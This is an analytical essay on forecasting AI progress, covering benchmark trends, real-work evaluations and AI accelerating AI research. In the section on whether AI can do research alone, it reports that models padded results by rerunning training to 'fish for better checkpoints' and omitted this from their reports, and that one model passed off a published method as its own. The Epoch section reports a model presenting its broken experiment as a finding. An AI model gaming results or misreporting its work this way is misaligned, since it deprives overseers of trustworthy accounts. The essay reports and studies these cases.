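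Mitchell cites Ng to make the opposite point. In 2016 Ng also wrote that AI could probably automate, then or soon after, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Mitchell thinks he badly underestimated how complex perception is. Ng may therefore have expected too much progress in one area and failed to foresee most of the progress in others.

Erdil's main target is a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. The calculation goes roughly as follows:

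1. Language models could affect about 20% of tasks, measured by wages.
2. Automation would be worth the cost for 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. Costs on these tasks would fall by 15%, so productivity on them would rise by 1/0.85 − 1, or about 17.6%.
4. The overall gain is 4.6% × 17.6%, or about 0.8%.

Erdil considers this reasonable for a slightly better version of the language models of the time. But the 20% describes what those models could do, and it is assumed to stay fixed for a decade. If the share rose to 60%, the gain would triple to 2.4%. That calculation leaves the other assumptions unchanged, and a forecaster who expected much more capable AI would have to reconsider the savings too.

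When a task has no trend to extrapolate, Erdil prefers to estimate how hard it is, using the human brain as proof that it is possible. He puts the brain's total computation by the age of 30 at about 10²⁴ operations, which the largest training runs passed around 2023. AI still lacks a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He assumes that the computation needed to find one lies between what people have already used, perhaps 10³⁰ operations, and a theoretical limit for evolution of 10⁴⁵, and he treats each tenfold step in that range as equally likely to be enough. If people use 1,000 times as much by 2030, they cover 3 of the 15 steps, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true chance is higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

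Unlike extrapolation, this produces a number, but the number depends on a range nobody has measured. If the upper limit were 10³⁶, the same reasoning would give 50% instead of 20%.

ARC-AGI-3 is a good example of Erdil's point, though its designers built it to test Chollet's. Scores were below 1% in March 2026, and a forecaster who looked only at those scores would have had no reason to expect 62.7% by September.

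### A ten-task economy

Both mistakes can come from the same data, as in a hypothetical economy with ten tasks that each take up a tenth of all working time. AI succeeds 60% of the time on four of the tasks, and its scores on them rise by ten points a year. It scores zero on the other six, so those tasks have no trend.

Two forecasters predict how much of the work AI will be able to do in four years. Both correctly expect it to reach 100% on the four measured tasks. The first assumes the other six tasks will follow and predicts 100% of all work. The second extends each task's own trend, which leaves those six at zero, and predicts 40%.

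| Zero-score tasks that AI masters | Share of work AI can do | First forecast | Second forecast | Maximum output per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60 points too high | Correct | 1.7 times today's |
| 3 | 70% | 30 points too high | 30 points too low | 3.3 times |
| 5 | 90% | 10 points too high | 50 points too low | 10 times |
| 6 | 100% | Correct | 60 points too low | No limit from human labour |

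The first forecaster risks the first-step fallacy and the second makes the mistake Erdil describes. More data on the four measured tasks wouldn't resolve their disagreement, which is entirely about the other six.

The last column assumes that every product needs all ten tasks and that AI's share takes no human time. If people still do a share h of the work, output per human hour can rise by a factor of at most 1/h. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* applies this rule, known as Amdahl's law, to AI. Under this rule, automating the first few tasks raises output much less than automating the last few. Erdil is therefore right that most of the economic effect may come from tasks AI can't do yet, and the critics are right that a single unautomated task can limit the gains from automating the rest.

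A score of zero also doesn't show which tasks will stay at zero. Suppose AI's true success rate on one task was 0.1% this year, up from 0.01% last year, and its odds of success keep growing tenfold a year. It will reach 1% next year, 9% the year after and 50% in the third year. On another task, it never improves. A test with 100 questions would probably show zero for both tasks in both years. Even a straight line drawn through the first task's true success rates would predict 50% in about 550 years instead of three.

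### Evidence that would separate the positions

The next version of ARC, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and may provide some evidence. According to Faisal, it is meant to test whether AI can create new ideas. If current models have a general ability to learn, models released before the test should do fairly well on it. If developers have mostly improved their models by practising for each version, scores should start near zero and rise as companies practise for this one. But ARC Prize designs its tests to measure what AI still lacks, so a low starting score would partly result from the choice of tasks. Unfamiliar tasks chosen at random, as most of the Atari games were, would make a fairer test.

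Tracking how agents improve at one job over several months without retraining would also help. Chollet's objection would be much weaker if saved experience began to help with new kinds of task, which it hardly did in *Continual-ARC*. For Drexler's proposal, the useful measure is how much human work it takes to add a new skill. If that work falls towards zero, it matters less whether any single system can learn by itself.

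To test Erdil's objection, forecasters could draw up a broad list of tasks now, including many on which AI scores zero, and record each year which scores begin to rise. If AI mainly spreads to tasks similar to those it already does, ordinary extrapolation will work well enough. Erdil instead expects scientific reasoning to come before perception and movement, because evolution has given people very efficient methods for perceiving and moving. If scores on most of the listed tasks stayed at zero for many years while scores on familiar benchmarks kept rising, that would support Dreyfus.

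*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* made a similar list in about early 2025. It predicted that nearly all of its signs would appear by the end of 2026 if AGI were coming fast. One possible sign was superhuman mathematics, and AI has since solved famous open problems. Others were continuous learning, for which the evidence is still poor, and reasoning models extending their success to tasks without clear right and wrong answers. Marcus expects recent models to do best where answers can be checked. Large gains on work that only an experienced person can judge would be evidence against his view, and much better evidence of general ability than another record in mathematics.

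## Do benchmark trends describe real work?

METR's tasks differ from most jobs, so finishing a week-long task doesn't necessarily mean that AI can do a week of an employee's work. AI's *level* may be lower in real work than on benchmarks, or its *growth* may be slower. If only the level is lower, the benchmark trend still predicts real work, but with a delay. A time horizon 33 times shorter is about five doublings behind, or 18 months at METR's latest rate. If growth is slower too, the gap widens every year, and the benchmark trend becomes less reliable the further a forecaster extends it.

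### Why benchmark scores can mislead

The newsletter Understanding AI notes that most benchmarks use tasks that are "well-defined, self-contained, and easily verified". Researchers prefer such tasks because a program can score thousands of attempts cheaply. But developers can also use such automatic scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, so benchmarks include many of the tasks that training improves most. Training is harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

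Developers can also train for a particular test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of METR's tasks lasting between one minute and 16 hours came from a collection with published descriptions. It suggests that a company could raise a model's time horizon by training it on cybersecurity contests, which supplied many of the tasks that take a few hours. The model would get better at those contests, but its longer time horizon would be poor evidence of skill at anything else.

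Some tasks also have flaws that an AI can exploit. In January 2026, METR changed the definitions of 40 of its tasks and removed others, usually because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or an AI could easily get the points without doing the work.

Test questions can leak into training data too, for example through websites that discuss the answers. If a model has memorised half the questions on a test and would otherwise get 60% right, it scores 80%. Hidden tests such as the ARC-AGI-3 games reduce this problem, though developers can still train models on similar material. The effect on a trend depends on whether leaks become more common. If they lengthen every model's time horizon by the same factor, the trend overstates the time horizons but still shows the correct growth rate.

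Real jobs also involve context that benchmarks leave out. An employee may know why a colleague wrote a piece of code in an odd way, and often has to work out what the manager wants before starting. In such work, how long a task takes a person may be a weaker guide to how hard it is for a model. On one set of freelance software jobs, a model's success rate didn't correlate with the price of the job, which should have roughly reflected the hours an engineer needed.

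Even among benchmarks, time horizons vary greatly with the kind of work. In 2025, METR found that horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived screens poorly.

### METR's judgement tasks

METR's November 2026 update included tasks where success is partly a matter of opinion. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' report describes capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

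Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR described the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" on these design tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These accounts seem to conflict, but both can be true if a design can be competent enough to pass without being one that METR would want to use.

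The designs are evidence that the models are less capable at this kind of work than at software, where they can finish week-long tasks. They are much weaker evidence about how fast the models are improving. The change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" over a year shows improvement, but these descriptions are too imprecise to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

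### Could AI do Epoch AI's work?

Epoch AI tested models on jobs that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, published in October. Models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch AI judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to AI.

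Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that these scores don't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements first. Staff would have had to reject or revise every output.

Models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks involving judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' answers so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A human researcher can make the same mistake, but a supervisor would expect them to notice that the experiment was broken. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but still produced a cluttered chart.

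In November, Epoch AI published results for six models, including two newer ones. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

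GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two have nearly the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their index scores therefore did not reflect a large difference in how well they did this work. On a hypothetical checklist of ten independent requirements, a model that met each one 65% of the time would meet all ten about 1% of the time, while a model that met each one 82% of the time would meet all ten about 14% of the time. A moderate rise in the average can therefore mean that many more drafts meet every requirement.

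The results also show why scores on a workplace test are hard to read as a trend. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points in about a month while OpenAI's gained none. Epoch AI had also removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that AI has mastered keeps the test useful for comparing models, but a chart of the average score would then understate progress, because only tasks AI hasn't mastered remain.

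Another test of professional work ranks the same two models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks created with help from 14 specialist firms, though the model does badly at software engineering. The tasks come from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, that the researchers chose because they expect frontier AI to be most valuable there. "Real work", like "general intelligence", is not a single thing, so an employer would do best to test models on its own tasks.

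### Inside OpenAI and Google

Companies that build AI also use it, so they can measure its success on work that somebody wanted done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures this for research tasks that the company's staff delegated to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the estimated share that agents completed without anyone stepping in.

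| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These averages cover very different kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running a trained model).

Ramez Naam used such data to argue that benchmark trends badly mislead forecasters. He estimated models' time horizons on METR's scale from their capability-index scores. At an 80% success rate, his estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times the horizon he took from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. He also estimated that the best model available on September 1 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios put OpenAI's figure at about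 12 minutes and Google's at about 9.

A 12-minute horizon at 80% success is compatible with a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, because success falls only slowly as tasks get longer. Applying METR's formula to the two success rates for October, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes.

The choice of success rate matters even more for growth. For March, the formula gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. The 50% horizon therefore doubled about every five months from March to October, fairly close to METR's 3.6 months. At the rate the 80% horizon grew, it would take 19 months to double. Naam likewise found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predicted, so the gap between the horizon and those trends was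 widening.

However, the growth of the 80% horizon is very uncertain because this calculation uses tasks lasting hours to estimate success on tasks lasting minutes. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 31% instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper, implying more success on short tasks, and the 80% horizon would be 32 minutes instead of 16. It would then also have doubled about every five months. OpenAI's staff also delegated a different mix of tasks in October, so some of the improvement may come from better choices about what to delegate.

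#### Impossible tasks

Naam's critics object that some real tasks are impossible, for example because the agent lacks permission to open a file or the researcher's idea is wrong. If a fifth of tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds only 80% of the time, so an agent's 80% horizon stays near zero however much it improves. METR tries to remove broken tasks, so impossible tasks lower the horizon more in company data than on the benchmark.

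The next table shows the same calculation using OpenAI's success rates. The calculation assumes that agents fail every impossible task and that the share of impossible tasks is the same in both months and at every task length. The actual share in OpenAI's data may be quite different from any share in the table.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | Doubling time |
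|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 4.5 hours | 3 months |

Impossible tasks are a good objection to the claim about growth, because if 20% of tasks were impossible, most of the apparent slowdown would disappear. They are a weaker objection to the claim about the level, because the same 20% would raise the horizon less than threefold, leaving most of the 33-fold gap. About half of all tasks would have to be impossible to close most of that gap.

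#### The choice of index

Critics also doubt that the capability index is the right starting point, but an error of a few points would explain little of a 33-fold gap. The general index can be off by that much for a particular skill. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored two points lower in software engineering than overall. The index has risen by about 19 points a year while horizons doubled a little more than three times a year, so one doubling corresponds to nearly six points. A three-point error would therefore change the estimated horizon by a factor of about 1.4. A 33-fold gap would require an error of almost 30 points, more than the whole gain from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2.

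The estimate of 26.7 hours looks too high. METR found directly in November that recent models can finish tasks of about 40 hours, a working week, presumably at its usual 50% success rate. In earlier models the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which would make it about 7 to 10 hours here, still 33 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. The 133-fold gap is probably exaggerated, but the 33-fold gap agrees well with METR's measurements.

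#### Differences between companies

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so that data from OpenAI and Google don't describe the best AI. Such a lead wouldn't affect Naam's ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's horizon with an estimate for the same model. It could affect the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare each company's horizon with an estimate for the best model from any developer, because that model may be better than the ones the company's staff were using.

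Naam replies that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's and urges it to do so. Anthropic has reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, but "leading" means completing most of a task under human supervision. Nobody can convert that share into a time horizon. Outside reviewers have seen more, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

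Google's assessment is closer to Naam's view. Its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, although AI is automating some parts of the work.

#### Whose hours?

Part of the gap may come from how METR and OpenAI measure human time. METR's times are for newcomers to a project, such as the contractors who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's times are for its own researchers, who already know the code, a 12-minute task at OpenAI might take one of METR's contractors between one and three and a half hours. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to between 2-fold and 7-fold.

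The gap still matters to an employer, whose staff already know their jobs, but AI may not have failed at anything it could do on the benchmark.

### Does AI make software developers faster?

Time horizons describe what AI can finish alone, but most employers want to know how much time it saves. The best evidence comes from controlled trials. In a 2025 study, METR randomly chose which tasks experienced developers could use AI for. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that models from early 2025 slowed the developers down by 19%, although the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

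A capable AI tool can waste time. For example, a developer who delegates a two-hour task might spend 45 minutes writing instructions and checking the result, then have to do the whole task by hand if the AI fails.

| AI's success rate | Developer's average time | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 hours 21 minutes | 18% more time |
| 50% | 1 hour 45 minutes | 13% less time |
| 80% | 1 hour 9 minutes | 43% less time |

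The developer breaks even at a success rate of 37.5%. AI can improve considerably without saving any time until it passes that rate, after which each improvement saves more time. Better instructions or faster checks would lower the break-even rate, so time savings don't have to follow the benchmark trend closely.

METR's later study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which is probably an underestimate. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists this update and a different approach, which estimates time savings from transcripts of coding agents at work. Bias in who took part in the later study makes it hard to calculate a rate of improvement from the two trials, though at face value they suggest that AI went from slowing developers down to speeding them up slightly.

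More recent evidence from OpenAI suggests larger savings, though it comes from opinions and usage. In a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. By that estimate, six people with agents would be worth ten without them, a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Such answers deserve some scepticism, because the developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

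In October the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports daily use of up to $23,000. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, eleven times as much as before. The company evidently finds the agents useful, but running time doesn't measure the quality of their work, and some researchers complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgement.

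### Lower level or slower growth?

There is strong evidence that AI performs worse in real work than on benchmarks. METR's judgement tasks, Epoch AI's test and OpenAI's internal data all support this, although the size of the gap depends on the task and on whose hours are counted.

There is much less evidence about growth. OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks at least doubled in seven months, which doesn't suggest that performance on real work has stalled. But OpenAI expects overall research progress to be slower than the growth in its measures of agent use and success. *Research acceleration* (2026), its earlier report from September, explains that research has many possible bottlenecks. The same report announced an automated "research intern" that could do some well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is a much lower standard than doing most tasks of that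 length, and a month later OpenAI's agents were completing about a third of delegated tasks lasting four to eight hours.

For a forecaster, the growth rate matters more than the present level. The next table shows how long it would take to reach an 80% horizon of one working month, starting either from 12 minutes, as in OpenAI's data, or from a horizon 33 times as long. It uses METR's doubling time and two doubling times calculated from OpenAI's success rates.

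| Present 80% horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 5 months | Every 19 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 hours | 17 months | 23 months | 7 years |
| 12 minutes | 35 months | 4 years | 15 years |

At METR's rate, starting from the lower level delays the date by a year and a half. With the same 12-minute starting point, the fastest and slowest growth rates give dates more than twelve years apart. The slowest rate is also the least certain, because a few impossible tasks or a small error in one success rate could change it greatly.

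A company could measure growth much better by setting aside a few hundred real tasks, removing the impossible ones, and running every new model on the same set. That would separate improvements in the models from changes in what people delegate to them. The set would need both easy and very hard tasks to stay useful for several years, and the company would have to keep it out of its training data.

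## Will the trend keep its pace?

A trend continues only as long as its causes do, so extending an AI trend also means forecasting those causes. Developers improve their models by using more computation and data, finding better methods and putting more labour into research. The next table gives rough growth rates, mostly from Epoch AI estimates made around 2024, before AI did much of the research itself.

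| Input | Approximate growth | What could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Four- to fivefold a year | Money, electricity and chips |
| Training text | Roughly threefold a year | The amount of text people have written |
| Better methods | Roughly threefold a year | Ideas get harder to find, and testing them takes computation |
| Research labour | Much slower than computation | The supply of skilled people, unless AI does the work |

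If computation grows fourfold a year and the efficiency of methods grows threefold, effective computation, the product of the two, grows 12-fold. If computation grew only twofold, effective computation would still grow sixfold. A capability that rises with the logarithm of effective computation would then improve only about 28% more slowly, even though the yearly growth factor had halved. The real slowdown would probably be larger, because researchers also need computation for the experiments that lead to better methods.

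### What could slow progress down?

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs was growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a company that spends $1 billion on a run today would spend $80 billion on one in five years. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI has kept up so far, growing about 4.8-fold in 2025, but it can't outgrow the world economy forever.

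New supplies of electricity and chips take years to build up, however much a company is willing to pay. In another 2024 study, Epoch AI judged that training runs 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would probably be possible by 2030, with power and chips as the tightest constraints. If training runs keep growing fourfold each year from GPT-4's release in 2023, they will reach that size in a little under seven years. It is therefore much safer to extend the computation trend to about 2030 than beyond it.

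Training text may run out sooner. Epoch AI expected developers to use up the public stock of human writing between 2026 and 2032, though they can partly replace it with model-generated text and reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning may have given progress a one-time boost. Epoch AI found that growth in its capability index sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time companies began to build reasoning models and rely more on reinforcement learning. In a separate analysis, it found that the best scores had risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

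A company that spends little on reinforcement learning can increase that spending quickly, but only until it takes up most of the training budget. As an invented example, suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training computation and grows tenfold every six months, while the total grows fourfold a year. Reinforcement learning would use all the training computation after about 17 months, and from then on could grow only as fast as the total. If the index's growth then fell back to 6 points a year, a gain that now takes one year would take about three.

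There is no sign of this slowdown yet. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2, the index rose by about 19 points a year, faster than the 14 points that followed the first reasoning models. The argument is still a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume the pace since 2024 is permanent.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The main reason to expect faster progress is that AI now helps to build AI. METR studied how much it helps at Anthropic from August to October 2026. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and AI use.

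METR measured progress on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the new rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it would in two at the earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one large step with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument is harder to sustain once unreleased models are included.

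When METR included other developers' models, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because its figures understate Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. The public index gives a similar result, since 19 points a year is about 1.4 times 14, though the 19 comes from only two models. The choice of tests probably matters too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while advanced mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's.

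All these figures mainly describe tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI warned that, despite its earlier evidence of acceleration, progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. METR likewise limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks.

#### What caused the speed-up?

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR guesses AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors were probably more important when the acceleration began in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

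Outsiders can roughly check the speed-up against public benchmarks, but they can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for people who had seen it.

Anthropic's statements also show how much a small difference in wording can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged in an August document that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In a confidential version of that document, the company's central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the confidential version.

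The number 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company meets when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agrees that catastrophic risks from them were low.

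Some forecasters who knew the public trends well had expected much less. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Their error suggests that outsiders' lack of knowledge about what is happening inside AI companies has become a serious limit on trend forecasts.

### How much faster are the researchers?

Researchers must more than double their speed to double the pace of progress. Cotra (2026) estimates the speedup needed in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the study and saw only its public version.

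Larger training runs supply part of the progress, and AI hasn't made that part faster. Cotra calculates that if training runs and better methods each normally supply half, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total (½ + 3 × ½ = 2). Because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain, she uses a range of two to three.

Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. A common simple model is:

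speed of finding better methods = (labour)^a × (computation for experiments)^(1−a)

Cotra sets *a* to 0.5, which gives labour and experiments equal weight. If computing power for experiments follows its previous trend, making progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. She then raises the estimate to about ten times as much, because ideas get harder to find and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner.

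Cotra compares a tenfold gain in labour here to a researcher getting ten days of work done in every calendar day. Turning each researcher into a team of ten would yield less, since teams waste effort on coordination. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

Other evidence suggests smaller gains. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that, if the new code is as good as the old, coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. In a broader METR (2026) survey about AI use, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast a factor of 2.5 for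 March 2027.

These figures measure different things, and the survey was not limited to Anthropic. Still, the gap between 2 and 10 is large. Cotra's model can explain METR's result only with a tenfold gain in labour, so the tenfold figure is not independent evidence for that result. If the true gain is much smaller, something else must account for part of the acceleration.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks the missing factor is compute for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more chips to test them. Like Greenblatt, Tadepalli uses the same kind of model with a = 0.55. If labour and compute for experiments both triple, methods improve three times as fast, and labour supplies 55% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying this share to METR's 80% gives 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's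 conclusion that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

METR ruled out faster growth in *training* computation as the explanation, but that does not answer this objection, because experiments are a separate use of chips. The two inputs do seem to have grown together at OpenAI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, and that OpenAI linked the rise to both its coding agent and more available computation.

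Whether to count the extra experiments as an effect of AI is partly a matter of definition, since AI made them worth running. The distinction matters for a forecast because a company can run many more copies of a better model, but can't get more chips and power nearly as quickly. An acceleration that also needs them may therefore reach a limit sooner.

### Can AI do the research by itself?

AI could greatly speed up human researchers and still be unable to replace them. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could invent a training method on their own. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access, and had to improve on a strong existing method for *post-training*, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. The researchers then compared the results with a method that humans had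 recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

Neither model came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. After Owen and Bye accounted for the slowdown and excluded gains from luck, 15% remained, apparently from copying methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

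Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores, so random variation looked like progress. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model with lucky scores. It mentioned the repeated runs only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its own. A person would therefore have to check everything such a model reports, which uses up some of the time it saves.

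Newer models did better but still fell short, even though they seemed to have memorised the human paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the published method without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. These failures suggest that AI still has difficulty carrying out research ideas as well as coming up with them.

This test covers only one invention, and the models had a modest budget by an AI company's standards. AI has also improved quickly at related work. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark reports that scores on a test of agents' ability to post-train other models rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 in about six months.

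The result is compatible with METR's estimate if AI writes the code and runs the experiments while people choose the ideas and check the results. But under Amdahl's law, that division of labour makes a tenfold gain hard to achieve. If those two human tasks took up a quarter of researchers' time and AI did not speed up either one, the gain could be at most fourfold.

### Will the acceleration feed on itself?

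AI that speeds up research produces better AI, which speeds up research further. Whether this loop accelerates depends on how much each improvement adds to research effort compared with how much harder the next improvement is to find.

In an invented example, a capability index is rising by 20 points a year, so the next 5 points take three months. Each 5-point gain increases research effort by 20%. If the following 5 points require 20% more work than the previous 5, they also take three months, and the pace stays the same. If they require 32% more work, they take 10% longer (1.32 / 1.2 = 1.1), and progress slows. If they require only 8% more, they take 10% less time (1.08 / 1.2 = 0.9), and progress accelerates.

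| Total gain | Slowing | Constant | Self-accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 6.3 months | 6 months | 5.7 months |
| 20 points | 13.9 months | 12 months | 10.3 months |
| 40 points | 2.9 years | 2 years | 1.4 years |
| 80 points | 9 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 120 points | 22 years | 6 years | 2.3 years |

After six months, the three paths differ by less than three weeks. Epoch AI's interval for the score of a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, runs from 151.5 to 158.4, which is about four months of progress at this rate. It would therefore be impossible to tell the paths apart at six months, and hard even after a year. By the time the index has gained 80 points, the slowest path is seven years behind the fastest. On the self-accelerating path, a gain of any size takes at most 30 months, though in reality something would stop growth before then.

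One year of doubled pace is not enough to tell which path AI is on. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the study is strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards if the supply of computing power stays fixed.

He reaches this view by looking at each step of the loop. Better models added much more research labour than he had expected. The extra labour sped up progress, and researchers did not run short of computation for experiments. This is evidence against the view of some economists that a shortage would appear almost at once. A shortage could still appear later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. Some methods may also work only in larger models, so researchers would need larger training runs to discover them. Some of the recent progress also came because reinforcement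 learning was an unusually productive area, not because of greater effort.

Davidson treats labour, not computation, as the input that grew faster. If Tadepalli is right about experiments, computation grew faster too, and the past year is weaker evidence about whether labour alone can sustain the acceleration. Companies could largely resolve this by publishing how much computation they use for experiments.

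Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, even without a self-reinforcing loop. A forecaster who doubts that AI will improve itself without limit can therefore still expect progress to be faster than the old trend.

### How often do technologies jump?

Forecasters can still follow smooth acceleration on a chart. A *discontinuity* is a sudden jump far above the trend, which extrapolation would not predict. AI Impacts looked for such jumps in nearly 40 historical trends, from the size of ships to the temperatures at which materials become superconductors. It measured each jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier trend's pace.

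It found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. They included the first transatlantic telegraph, the first nuclear weapons and the George Washington Bridge, whose main span was almost twice as long as the previous record. The first nuclear weapons increased explosive power per kilogram by as much as thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate. Large jumps therefore do happen, but rarely, and they are probably rarer in technology as a whole than in this sample, because the researchers deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them.

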